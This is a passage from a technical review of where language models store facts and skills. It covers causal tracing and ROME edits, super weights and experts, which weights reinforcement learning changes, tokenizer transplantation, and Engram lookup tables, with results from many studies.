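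Geva's and Meng's studies used models that were small and weak by current standards, so their findings about those particular models are now mainly of historical interest. Their picture of feed-forward layers as memories and attention as moving information is still the usual starting point. But ROME's success shows only that changing one matrix is enough to change the answer, and "Seattle" could have been stored somewhere else. Meng and colleagues suggested that any of the middle layers could hold any given fact.

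### Tracing is a poor guide to editing

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing should work best in the layer it identifies. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and 28 layers. They chose 652 facts that the model already knew and edited each fact at nine different layers. For the Space Needle, noise had cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so there was plenty for tracing to restore. They measured an edit's success as

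rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. They then checked how much of the variation in this score they could predict from the choice of layer, and how much from the tracing effect there.

| Used to predict ROME's success | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

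The tracing result added almost nothing to predictions of how well a ROME edit would work once the edited layer was known. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). ROME could change many facts by editing layer 6 even though tracing had placed them in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% may reflect the last layer's poor results. But Hase and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, a method that edits several layers, and other goals such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, so tracing had more room to help, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage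 points.

Tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation even when the model was trained to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task that closely copies the tracing procedure. This was one of the larger gains.

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where activations carry a fact, which is a different question from where an edit will change the model's answer. Each layer adds its output to the running vector, so a strong enough edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. This fits Meng and colleagues' suggestion that many layers could store the same fact. Hase and colleagues acknowledge, however, that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it should matter where information enters.

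Tracing is also more reliable on average than for individual facts. Based on tracing, Meng and colleagues focused on feed-forward components and the last token of the subject, and on average ROME works better there than at other tokens. Tracing is therefore reasonable evidence about the type of component and the position in the sentence, but not about which layer to edit for a given fact.

If an edit can work far from where a fact is stored, a successful edit is weak evidence of the fact's location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) showed this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had used probes (small classifiers that read a property from activations) to choose 16 heads that seemed to represent truthfulness. Shifting these heads' outputs made answers more truthful, and the same simple method worked much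 less well on random heads.

Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, 16 random heads were often as good as the 16 chosen by probes, and both did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. Among 24 random single heads, five were as effective as the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had scored well on the probes. The original gap between probe-chosen and random heads seems to have come from a weak editing method. The same problem applies to the 18 token vectors that enabled LLaMA-7B to translate.

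### Separating memorised text from reasoning

Removing weights and comparing the damage across tasks avoids some of these problems. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues did this in OLMo-2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). They split feed-forward matrices into directions and removed those with low curvature, along which moving the weights hardly changes the model's average error.

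A matrix W can be written as a sum of simple components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with curvature ≈ λᵢμⱼ for each component

The vectors vⱼ are the main directions of variation in the activations entering the matrix, and μⱼ measures the strength of each. The vectors uᵢ and strengths λᵢ are the equivalents for the gradients at the matrix's output. Cᵢⱼ is how much of each component W contains. A component has high average curvature if many inputs rely on it. A memorised passage may also depend strongly on some direction, but other passages depend on different directions, so each passage contributes little to the average.

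In layers 23 to 25 of 32, the researchers ranked the components by curvature, kept the highest-ranked ones that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. The table compares the edited model's scores with the original's.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
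| Arithmetic and other maths | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model could still find a fact in a text it was given but was worse at recalling one from memory. This contrast is especially useful because both tasks require the model to understand a question and produce an answer. Recall fell most for rare facts. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while accuracy on questions such as naming a country's largest city hardly changed.

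In a word problem about sheep, the original and edited models both worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The original correctly added these to get 260, but the edited model added them incorrectly and got 220. On a harder exam, the model's maths score fell from 23.4% to 15.8% after the edit, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

Merullo and colleagues chose which layers to edit and how much to remove by checking how well each setting suppressed memorised text, so the large drop in recitation partly reflects that selection. But they ran the final test on separate passages and on historical quotations that had played no part in the choice. The gap between logic and arithmetic is more informative because they weren't trying to produce it. The edit also did some general damage, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8.

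The reason for arithmetic's fragility is still unclear. Merullo and colleagues think the model may have memorised many sums, or may calculate them with a precise mechanism that a small disturbance can break. They don't claim to have erased the memorised text permanently, since further training might bring it back.

Their edit changed only the matrices that control how strongly each memory is activated. Recall got worse even though the edit left the second feed-forward matrix unchanged. ROME edits that second matrix, and in Geva and colleagues' account it holds the values. Both matrices are therefore involved in recalling a fact, and neither can be called its sole location.

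The study also compared removing directions with removing individual weights. BalancedSubnet, which trains on examples of memorised text to learn which individual feed-forward weights to switch off, reduced exact recitation of similar passages from 99.9% to 6.0%, but the model could still complete 60.0% of the historical quotations. With low-curvature directions removed instead, the model recited 3.4% of the passages and completed 16.1% of the quotations. A simpler method that selects directions without any data did about as well, at 3.0% and 17.5%. Directions may be a better unit than single weights for removing memorised text, although BalancedSubnet may have done worse on the quotations because it was trained on a different kind of text.

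### Weights and experts that a model cannot lose

Some individual weights matter enormously. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identifies one in the second feed-forward matrix of an early layer of Llama-7B, and compares the effect of setting it to zero with the effect of removing 7,000 other unusually large weights.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
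|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, its main activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

This "super weight" helps produce one huge activation, which skip connections carry through the rest of the model. Without it, Llama-7B gives too much probability to common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. With the weight removed, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the huge activation recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must have other effects too.

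The super weight is a single number, so it can't contain the answers to seven different tests. It is necessary in the same way as the input embedding, because the whole computation depends on it. Some of the 7,000 weights that the model could do without were larger than the super weight, so a weight's size is an imperfect guide to its importance. This matters for the pruning studies that rank weights by size.

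Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in all five models where they used published super weights. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951. In five other models, they removed the two largest weights and saw no effect. They conclude that super weights aren't universal, but they chose these weights by size, whereas Yu, Wang and colleagues found super weights by looking for spikes in activations. The five unaffected models may have super weights that a search by size would miss.

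Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether critical weights are good ones to train. They trained between 100 and 8,192 of OLMo-1B's largest weights on a science quiz and froze everything else. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 random weights in the same type of matrix, accuracy rose to 64.2%, although they ran this control only once. Most of the weights in the first group were probably large without being super weights, since the published list for OLMo-1B has only two. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the weights a model needs most are the best ones to train.

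A model may be able to learn to do without a super weight. According to a forum post, *Superweight Surgery*, training a small patch to one row of a matrix in OLMo-1B recovered about 93% of the performance lost by deleting a super weight, without relearning its original value. Sensitive weights also occur outside the feed-forward matrices. When *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) multiplied a single normalisation weight in LLaMA2-13B by ten, perplexity rose to 4,363.

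Mixture-of-experts models have a larger-scale version of the same effect. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Average accuracy on nine tasks fell from 70.2% to 55.0%, while removing random experts made no difference. The score fell from 89.6% to 42.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but only from 79.5% to 76.1% on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions.

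Su and colleagues emphasise the effect on mathematical reasoning, but the results don't show that these three experts specialise in maths, because the loss on HellaSwag was similar once we allow for guessing. A model that guesses gets about 25% on HellaSwag, a four-way multiple-choice test, and almost nothing on GSM8K. The HellaSwag score fell from 59.6% to 39.3%, which is 59% of the model's margin over guessing, compared with a 53% loss on GSM8K.

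The results for the larger DeepSeek-R1 also suggest general damage. Removing ten experts cut its score on a maths test from 97.6% to 4.0% and its score on a coding test from 63.4% to zero. It scored 5.1% on a multiple-choice science exam, well below chance, so it was probably failing to produce usable answers. Perplexity rose only from 3.3 to 5.2, which means the model could still predict the next token of existing text fairly well, but it could not write a long solution of its own.

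Su and colleagues found that removing these experts damages the model by disrupting attention. The experts produce huge activations at a few tokens, often called attention sinks, that absorb much of the model's attention. Without these activations, the normal attention pattern collapses. A feed-forward component can therefore be critical because attention depends on it, even if it stores no facts or skills of its own.

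### How precise a location does the evidence support?

There is fairly good evidence about which types of component hold which abilities. In the models tested, feed-forward layers do much of the factual recall, and attention moves the results to where they are needed. Attention weights may store information too, since Wang and Veitch showed that training them can change the factual claims a model outputs.

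Evidence about depth is less consistent. Meng and colleagues found their strongest effect about a third of the way up GPT-2 XL, whereas Merullo and colleagues got their best results about three quarters of the way up OLMo-2 7B. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) found that the lower layers of the Pythia models were the most involved in memorising and forgetting training text. These studies used different models and measured different things, so all three could be right. A claim that facts are in the middle layers is incomplete without the model, the kind of fact and the test.

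Groups of directions within matrices currently separate abilities best, but the groups are large and the separation is partial. The edited OLMo model kept about three quarters of its factual recall and two thirds of its maths. None of these studies found a single direction in the weights for each ability. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts earlier evidence that a single direction can separate reasoning questions from factual ones, but that direction is in the model's activations, not its weights. It may help identify what kind of question a model is processing, but it doesn't show which weights produce the answer.

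The evidence on single weights supports only claims about what a whole model needs to work. Eichin and colleagues removed memorised text by changing a small set of influential weights, so changes to small sets may sometimes have more specific effects.

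## Which weights change when a trained model is adapted?

Reinforcement learning usually leaves most of a trained model's weights unchanged and spreads its changes over nearly all the matrices in the layers. Supervised fine-tuning usually changes most of the weights. Neither seems to change the input embedding much. The number of changed weights depends heavily on rounding and on the training method, and a model can reach the same score by changing very different numbers of weights, so the changed weights don't reliably show where a new ability sits.

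### Counting changed weights

If θ⁰ and θ¹ are a model's n weights before and after training, the share that stays the same is

update sparsity = 1 − (number of weights with |θ¹ᵢ − θ⁰ᵢ| > ε) / n

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, count a weight as unchanged if it changes by no more than a tolerance ε of 0.00001, to allow for limited numerical precision. Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.01 the gap is about 0.00006, so rounding erases changes much smaller than that. Near 0.000001 the gap is less than 0.00000001, so the format can record much smaller changes, but a weight could double and still count as unchanged under the fixed tolerance.

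Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, therefore used a relative test, counting a weight as unchanged only if it moved by at most 0.1% of its own size. For bfloat16 values, that means it didn't move at all. By this test, 53.8% of the weights stayed the same when reinforcement learning turned a 1.5-billion-weight model into DeepScaleR, a maths model. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, used the fixed tolerance and got 77.4% for the same two models. Percentages from papers with different tests are therefore hard to compare.

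### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate a fixed set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, it usually writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Mukherjee and colleagues compared public models before and after each kind of training. Their reinforcement learning examples covered ten models and seven algorithms, including DPO, which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers.

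Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged.

Reinforcement learning changed a similar share of the weights in nearly every matrix, rather than concentrating its changes in a few layers. The exception was the normalisation weights, which hardly changed. The updates had 99.2–99.8% of the maximum possible rank, where rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix. An update can be sparse, changing few weights, and still have high rank. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix affects 0.1% of its weights but can give an update of full rank.

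However, a tiny change in one direction adds as much to an update's rank as a huge one. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, found full-rank updates in on-policy distillation, where a model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. They kept only the strongest 1% of directions in one such update, scaled them up to the update's original size, and recovered all of its gains in reasoning. The same procedure failed for supervised fine-tuning. A nearly full-rank update is therefore weak evidence that a model needs changes in all those directions.

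Yu and colleagues also compared three ways of training the same 1.5-billion-weight model. The last column gives the overall size of the change as a percentage of the overall size of the original weights.

| Further training | Weights unchanged | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.6% | 0.828% |
| Reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR) | 77.9% | 0.073% |
| On-policy distillation | 83.0% | 0.049% |

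Supervised fine-tuning moved the weights 17 times as far as on-policy distillation did. But it doesn't always change more of the weights than reinforcement learning does. JustRL, another reinforcement learning run from the same starting model, left only 34.7% of the weights unchanged, while one supervised model in Wu and colleagues' comparison kept 60.4% of its weights unchanged.

How many weights change seems to depend more on the training text than on the type of training. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on answers the model itself had written, 91.2% of its weights stayed the same. DPO on unfamiliar answers left only 6.8–7.7% unchanged. On-policy distillation also fits this explanation, since its feedback is detailed but applies to the model's own writing. A penalty for drifting away from the original model made almost no difference, with 69.8% of weights unchanged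 with it and 68.8% without it.

### Rounding and step size

A weight that looks unchanged may have received thousands of small updates. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same from one step to the next.

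Their explanation is that most steps are too small for the format. A bfloat16 value changes only if the update is larger than roughly 1/256 of the weight's size:

|Δw| > |w| / 256

A weight of 0.01 must move by about 0.00004 before its stored value changes. With a typical learning rate of 0.000003, the usual optimiser, Adam, moves each weight by about 0.000003 per step, so this takes about 13 steps in the same direction. Training software often keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights in which small steps can add up, but steps in opposite directions cancel out.

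Zhu and colleagues tested this by raising the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared. Both papers also cite an earlier finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the sparsity mostly or entirely vanished in 32-bit precision. Changes lost to rounding can't affect the saved model, so the saved model works without them. But which changes survive depends partly on the number format, which is unrelated to the ability the model is learning.

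The choice of optimiser affects how many weights change even more. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths with AdamW, a version of Adam, and with plain gradient descent (SGD). AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight, so weights with small gradients still get sizeable steps, whereas SGD makes each step proportional to the gradient. The AdamW model averaged 69.5% on six reasoning tests and the SGD model averaged 70.0%, but AdamW changed 8.7% of the weights, or about 700 million, while SGD changed fewer than 2 million. Locating the new skill by counting changed weights would therefore give answers that differ by a factor of several hundred.

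### Are the changed weights special?

Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) returned to the starting model and trained only the weights that had changed during full training, freezing the rest. The resulting model scored 72.2% on a set of 500 maths problems, compared with 69.8% after full training. Changing those weights was therefore enough, though changing others might have worked too.

Yu and colleagues ran the same kind of test with a random control. On competition maths, full distillation peaked at 35.5%. Training only the previously changed weights reached 35.1%, and training an equally large random set reached 32.9%, so the selection added only about two points.

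Much smaller sets can work if researchers choose them well. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, ranked weights before training by how strongly each one affects the model's own answers. Their measure is the diagonal Fisher information,

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(answer | prompt) / ∂θᵢ)²

where the model generates the answers itself. They proved that the expected gradient for a weight is at most c√Fᵢ, where c depends on the training method. If Fᵢ is tiny, training will barely push that weight unless c is large. For supervised fine-tuning, c grows as the example answers become less like the model's own, which would help to explain why unfamiliar text changes so many more weights.

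Training only the 0.1% of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's weights with the highest Fᵢ gave 85% of the improvement from training all the weights on maths, and training the top 5% gave 99%. Random sets of the same sizes did much worse. But Fᵢ contains no information about which answers are right. It identifies weights that strongly influence the answers to these prompts, whatever the model is then trained on, so it is better evidence of where a model is easy to change than of where it stores mathematics.

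Separate training runs tend to change some of the same weights. In the 2025 study, two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues saw similar overlap among five models trained on different data with different algorithms. When they rotated some of the starting model's attention matrices without changing its outputs, updates to those matrices no longer landed in the same positions, while updates to the untouched matrices still did. Individual weights are therefore a poor unit for localising an ability, because the position of an update depends on the particular set of weights used to represent the model's function.

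Two training runs may change the same weights in different directions. Wu and colleagues found that the updates of two reinforcement learning models with the same starting point were almost perpendicular in nearly every layer. Random noise could produce some of this, because long random vectors are usually close to perpendicular. But merging two such models also lowered accuracy on school maths problems relative to the average of the two, while merging two supervised models raised it. The reinforcement learning runs seem to have improved at the same task in different, partly incompatible ways.

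### How much do the embeddings change?

Few of these studies cover embeddings in much detail. The clearest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues' layer-by-layer comparison of 7-billion-weight models. In it, reinforcement learning seldom changed either the input or the output embedding, while supervised fine-tuning barely changed the input embedding but changed the output embedding substantially.

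In an untied model, an input vector gets a gradient only when its token appears in the text, while every output vector can get one at every step. This probably explains why supervised fine-tuning affects the input and output tables differently.

For the same reason, the share of unchanged weights probably understates the input table's role in learning. A fairer comparison with the layers would count only the rows for tokens that appeared in the training text.

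Changing the embedding table can be an effective way to adapt a model, even if ordinary training hardly changes it. For example, changing 18 token vectors got LLaMA-7B to translate.

### Freezing all the token vectors but one

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, measured how much of a result came from retraining the embeddings. They asked whether ordinary next-token training teaches a model to identify who did what to whom. For example, given the sentence "The dog took a long walk in the park" and the question "Who took a walk?", the model had to mark "the dog". The score, F1, measures how well the marked words match the right answer.

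They trained four small decoder-only models on Wikipedia text, froze the layers, and added a simple answer head that marks where the answer starts and ends. As a control, they did the same with random layers. In the main experiment they also trained every token vector. In a stricter version they trained only the vector for [SEP], a marker between the question and the sentence. The table gives F1 scores for the two larger models.

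| Weights in the layers | Token vectors trained | Pre-trained layers | Random layers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.9M | All | 43.6 | 25.5 | 18.1 |
| 18.9M | [SEP] only | 30.5 | 27.8 | 2.7 |
| 56.7M | All | 44.7 | 26.1 | 18.6 |
| 56.7M | [SEP] only | 31.6 | 28.0 | 3.6 |

The gap was 12–19 points across all four model sizes when every token vector could change. When only [SEP] was trainable, the gap was 3–4 points in the two larger models and not statistically significant in the two smaller ones.

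Griffiths and Musolesi attribute the larger gap both to what the layers had already learned and to adaptation in the embeddings. Training all the token vectors raised the score by about 13 points with pre-trained layers but lowered it by about 2 with random ones. The new vectors evidently couldn't do the task by themselves, and seem to have helped by making information in the trained layers easier to use, much as the 18 vectors did in LLaMA.

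The strict test may understate the capability stored in the layers. Pre-training had not used [SEP] as a separator, so the models had to learn the whole input format through a single vector. In the 18.9-million-weight model, that left 512 trainable embedding weights, compared with about 15.6 million in the main experiment. However, if the control models also had random token vectors, part of the 3–4 points could come from what pre-training had stored in the embedding table.

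Probes on the untouched pre-trained models give more direct evidence that capability sits in the layers. They scored about 10 points higher on the layers' activations than on the embeddings, as we'd expect, since a token's embedding doesn't depend on word order. But full fine-tuning scored 63.8 and 65.8 in the two larger models, so a lot of the final performance still depended on changing the layers. The models are tiny by current standards, so the gap may be quite different in larger ones.

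### Keeping the layers and replacing the embeddings

A tokenizer splits text into tokens. One designed mainly for English may break a Portuguese word into several pieces, which makes the model slower and more expensive to use. Replacing the tokenizer means replacing the embeddings too, because each token needs a vector. If the old layers still work with the new embeddings, their abilities can't depend on the exact tokens they were trained on.

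In 2020, Mikel Artetxe, Sebastian Ruder and Dani Yogatama trained a BERT-style model on English, froze its layers, and learned a new embedding table from text in another language. They then trained the English model on a task using English examples and replaced its embedding table with the new one. The resulting model was competitive with models trained on many languages from the start, even though its layers had never been trained on the second language. This suggests that some of what the layers learn from English applies to other languages.

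Newer methods can replace a table with no training at all. Goddard and Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, take new token vectors from a donor model that already uses the desired tokenizer. Since the two models use different directions, the method doesn't copy these vectors directly but describes each new token as a mixture of a few tokens that both models share:

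donor vector of new token ≈ Σ cₛ × donor vector of shared token s

new vector = Σ cₛ × original model's vector of shared token s

The weights cₛ are the same in both lines, so if a new token's embedding is roughly 0.6 of one shared token's plus 0.4 of another's in the donor, it gets the same mixture in the receiving model. This works to the extent that a rotation roughly aligns the two embedding spaces.

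*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used this method to put a Portuguese tokenizer into three Qwen3 models. The vocabulary shrank from 151,000 tokens to 49,000, which removed about 68% of the embedding weights. The models went from 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights to about 0.5, 1.5 and 3.7 billion. Before any further training, the models kept a substantial part of their performance on a set of harder benchmarks but got worse on an easier set that depends more on plain language modelling.

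The Qwen3 models of these sizes use weight tying, so the swap presumably replaced their output embeddings as well. That may explain the uneven damage. Approximate input vectors could still convey much of a text's meaning to the layers, but errors in the output vectors would directly distort next-token probabilities.

Another approach is to train the new embedding table while the layers stay frozen. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) runs the original model and the new one on the same text and adjusts the new input vectors until both models represent each stretch of text similarly. The researchers tried comparing the models at different layers. Results improved as the comparison moved up through the early layers, levelled off in the middle, and fell slightly near the end. They connect this with earlier evidence that a model assembles tokens into whole words in its early and middle layers.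 If so, the later layers may work mostly on words and phrases, and depend less on how the tokenizer split them.

Developers often train only the new token vectors first, then unfreeze the rest of the model. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) describes this as a useful rule of thumb with little theory behind it and notes that the new vectors' starting values strongly affect later performance.

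These swaps are good evidence that trained layers hold abilities that can remain when the embedding table is replaced. They don't show that the layers can work with any table, because both the transplanted vectors and the newly trained ones are designed to suit the existing layers, unlike the fixed codes, which the layers had to learn to use from the start of training.

This flexibility has limits in mathematics. Goddard and Neto found that transplantation significantly harmed mathematical reasoning when the two tokenizers split numbers differently. For example, one tokenizer might split 1234 into four single digits and another into "123" and "4". Layers that learned to add single digits have no obvious way to line up the columns when the digits are grouped this way. A model's arithmetic can therefore depend on whether its tokenizer matches its layers, even if the layers do all the calculation.

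## What happens when knowledge is moved into lookup tables?

Some developers have recently built models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights in extra lookup tables. When researchers switched off these tables in one model, it lost most of its ability to recall facts but could still answer questions about a text it was given. However, a model of the same size built without such tables recalls facts almost as well, so developers can partly choose where this knowledge goes.

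### What a table can replace

Any result that depends only on a single token can be calculated once for each token in the vocabulary and stored. In many current models, this includes the first layer's queries, keys and values before the model applies position information, because no information has yet moved between tokens. A table with one row per vocabulary token could replace the matrix multiplications that produce them.

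For results that depend on n tokens, a complete table needs Vⁿ rows. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that means

pairs: 128,000² ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁰

triples: 128,000³ ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁵

If every pair of tokens had a vector of 2,560 numbers, the table for pairs would hold about 42 trillion weights, 15 times as many as the whole of Kimi K3. Most of those rows would never be trained, because most pairs never occur in real text. A table of whole paragraphs would be useless even if it could be stored, since nearly every new paragraph would lead to an untrained row. Layers can process combinations of tokens that never appeared in training, so a model needs their computation for anything that depends on a long context.

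Lookup tables can also store information about n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. A hash function can turn any n-gram into a row number in a table of fixed size, although some unrelated n-grams will share rows. Names and set phrases are the best candidates because they are short and mean much the same thing wherever they appear. Ordinary models seem to need several layers to recognise them. In one earlier experiment with "Diana, Princess of Wales", the vector at "Wales" represented a country in the first three layers, a royal title in the fourth and fifth, and Diana only in the sixth. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, argue that this wastes layers on work that a table could do.

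### How Engram works

Cheng and Tian's group, from DeepSeek and Peking University, published their design, Engram, in January 2026. It adds n-gram tables to a mixture-of-experts model and keeps the ordinary input and output embeddings. At each position in the text, it works as follows:

1. Replace each token's number with one shared by its close variants, such as "Apple" and " apple". This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23%.
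2. Take the last two tokens and the last three tokens as two n-grams.
3. Apply eight different hash functions to each n-gram. Each function has its own table and picks one row from it.
4. Join the 16 rows into a single vector, e, of 1,280 numbers.
5. Calculate a gate, a number between 0 and 1, from e and the current running vector h.
6. Multiply the retrieved information by the gate and add it to h, just before the layer's attention part.

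Using eight tables limits the damage from shared rows. A table with 16 million rows has about 1,000 possible pairs and 130 million possible triples per row. But two n-grams that share a row in one table rarely share one in all eight, so their full vectors usually differ.

The gate is

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d )

and the layer adds α W_V e to the running vector. W_K and W_V are trained matrices, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, d is the model's width, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (The original design also passes the result through a small convolution, which mixes in a few neighbouring positions.) The retrieved vector e is the same wherever an n-gram appears, but h depends on everything the model has read so far. The gate can therefore shut out a row that doesn't suit the context, or one that mostly reflects some other n-gram.

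The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can work them out before the model runs and fetch the rows from ordinary memory instead of scarce GPU memory. Cheng and colleagues attached a 100-billion-weight table to a model with 8 billion weights, which slowed the model by only 2.8%. A large part of the appeal is that developers can add a huge number of weights this way without adding much computation.

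### Experts against tables at equal size

To test whether tables are a good use of weights, Cheng and colleagues trained two models with 26.7 billion weights each. One had 72 routed experts per layer. The other had 55, and the 5.7 billion weights this saved went into Engram tables at layers 2 and 15 of 30. Both had 3.8 billion active weights and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

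| Test | Experts only | With tables | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts, often about obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | +0.2 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 | +1.9 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 28.3 | 30.7 | +2.4 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 | +3.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 37.8 | 40.8 | +3.0 |
| C3 (reading comprehension in Chinese) | 60.1 | 63.6 | +3.5 |
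| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | +5.0 |

The model with tables did better on all of these benchmarks, but it improved least on PopQA and TriviaQA, which test factual recall. This is surprising, because a bigger store of facts should help most with recalling facts.

They also tested how to divide weights between experts and tables. They defined a model's spare weights as

spare = total − active

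leaving the ordinary input and output embeddings out of both counts. In models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion weights, they kept the total and active counts fixed and moved spare weights from experts to tables. Loss was lowest with about 20–25% of the spare weights in tables. In the larger model it fell from 1.7248 with experts only to 1.7109. Even with about 60% in tables, the models did about as well as with experts alone, but beyond that they got worse. The optimum was in roughly the same place at both sizes, although these sizes aren't far apart and both models had about ten times as many total as active weights.

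Another experiment varied only the size of the tables and kept the layers the same, a control that most scaling studies lack. It attached tables of up to about 13 billion weights to a 3-billion-weight model. As the tables grew, loss fell steadily, following a power law in the number of rows. Table weights therefore improve prediction even when the layers don't grow.

### Silencing the tables

The most direct evidence about what the tables contain comes from an experiment in which Cheng and colleagues set the tables' output to zero in a trained Engram model and left the rest of the model unchanged. The model kept only 29–44% of its original scores on factual benchmarks, with TriviaQA the lowest at 29%. It kept 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in a text supplied with the question, with C3 the highest at 93%.

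Guessing explains little of this contrast. C3 is multiple choice, but if guessing scores 25%, the model kept about 88% of its margin above that score.

The researchers concluded that Engram is the main store of the model's factual knowledge. But they cautioned that the layers always had the tables' output during training, so removing it puts the model in a state it never trained in. They thought this could add noise to tests that mix several abilities, so they concentrated on factual recall and reading comprehension, the two extremes. They did not use this removal test to estimate how much of the model's reasoning depends on the tables.

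The caveat also applies to factual recall. The 26.7-billion-weight model scored 50.7 on TriviaQA, and keeping 29% of that would leave it with about 15. The model with only experts scored 48.8, so experts can evidently store most of these facts when there are no tables. The drop therefore reflects how storage was split between tables and layers in this particular model during training, and is little evidence of what layers in general can hold.

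Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, repeated the test on two much larger released models while studying how to compress the models' lookup tables. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 196 billion weights in Engram tables, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 51 billion in tables of a similar design. The table gives accuracy before and after the researchers set every row of the lookup tables to zero.

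| Test | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Share kept | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 52.4 → 15.6 | 30% | 39.6 → 26.7 | 67% |
| NQ-open (questions typed into Google) | 32.7 → 23.4 | 71% | 32.9 → 27.8 | 84% |
| TriviaQA | 82.8 → 68.4 | 83% | 75.4 → 65.7 | 87% |
| CMMLU (Chinese exam questions) | 89.5 → 81.4 | 91% | 88.8 → 84.3 | 95% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept 83% of its TriviaQA score, compared with 29% in the original experiment, even though tables make up a larger share of its weights (26%, versus 21% in the earlier model). A likely reason is that it has 552 billion other weights and trained on 45 trillion tokens, over 170 times as many as the earlier model. Its layers probably learned the better-known facts as well, and depend on the tables mainly for obscure ones.

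The compression experiments support this. When Chen and colleagues stored DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's tables at about one bit per number, accuracy fell by 6.2 points on the quarter of PopQA questions with the least popular subjects but only 1.5 points on the quarter with the most popular. The gates show a similar pattern. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate was higher at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers" (0.20 to 0.26) than at "The" (0.035). The full model correctly named Anthony Burgess, but the model with compressed tables named Ellen Gilchrist.

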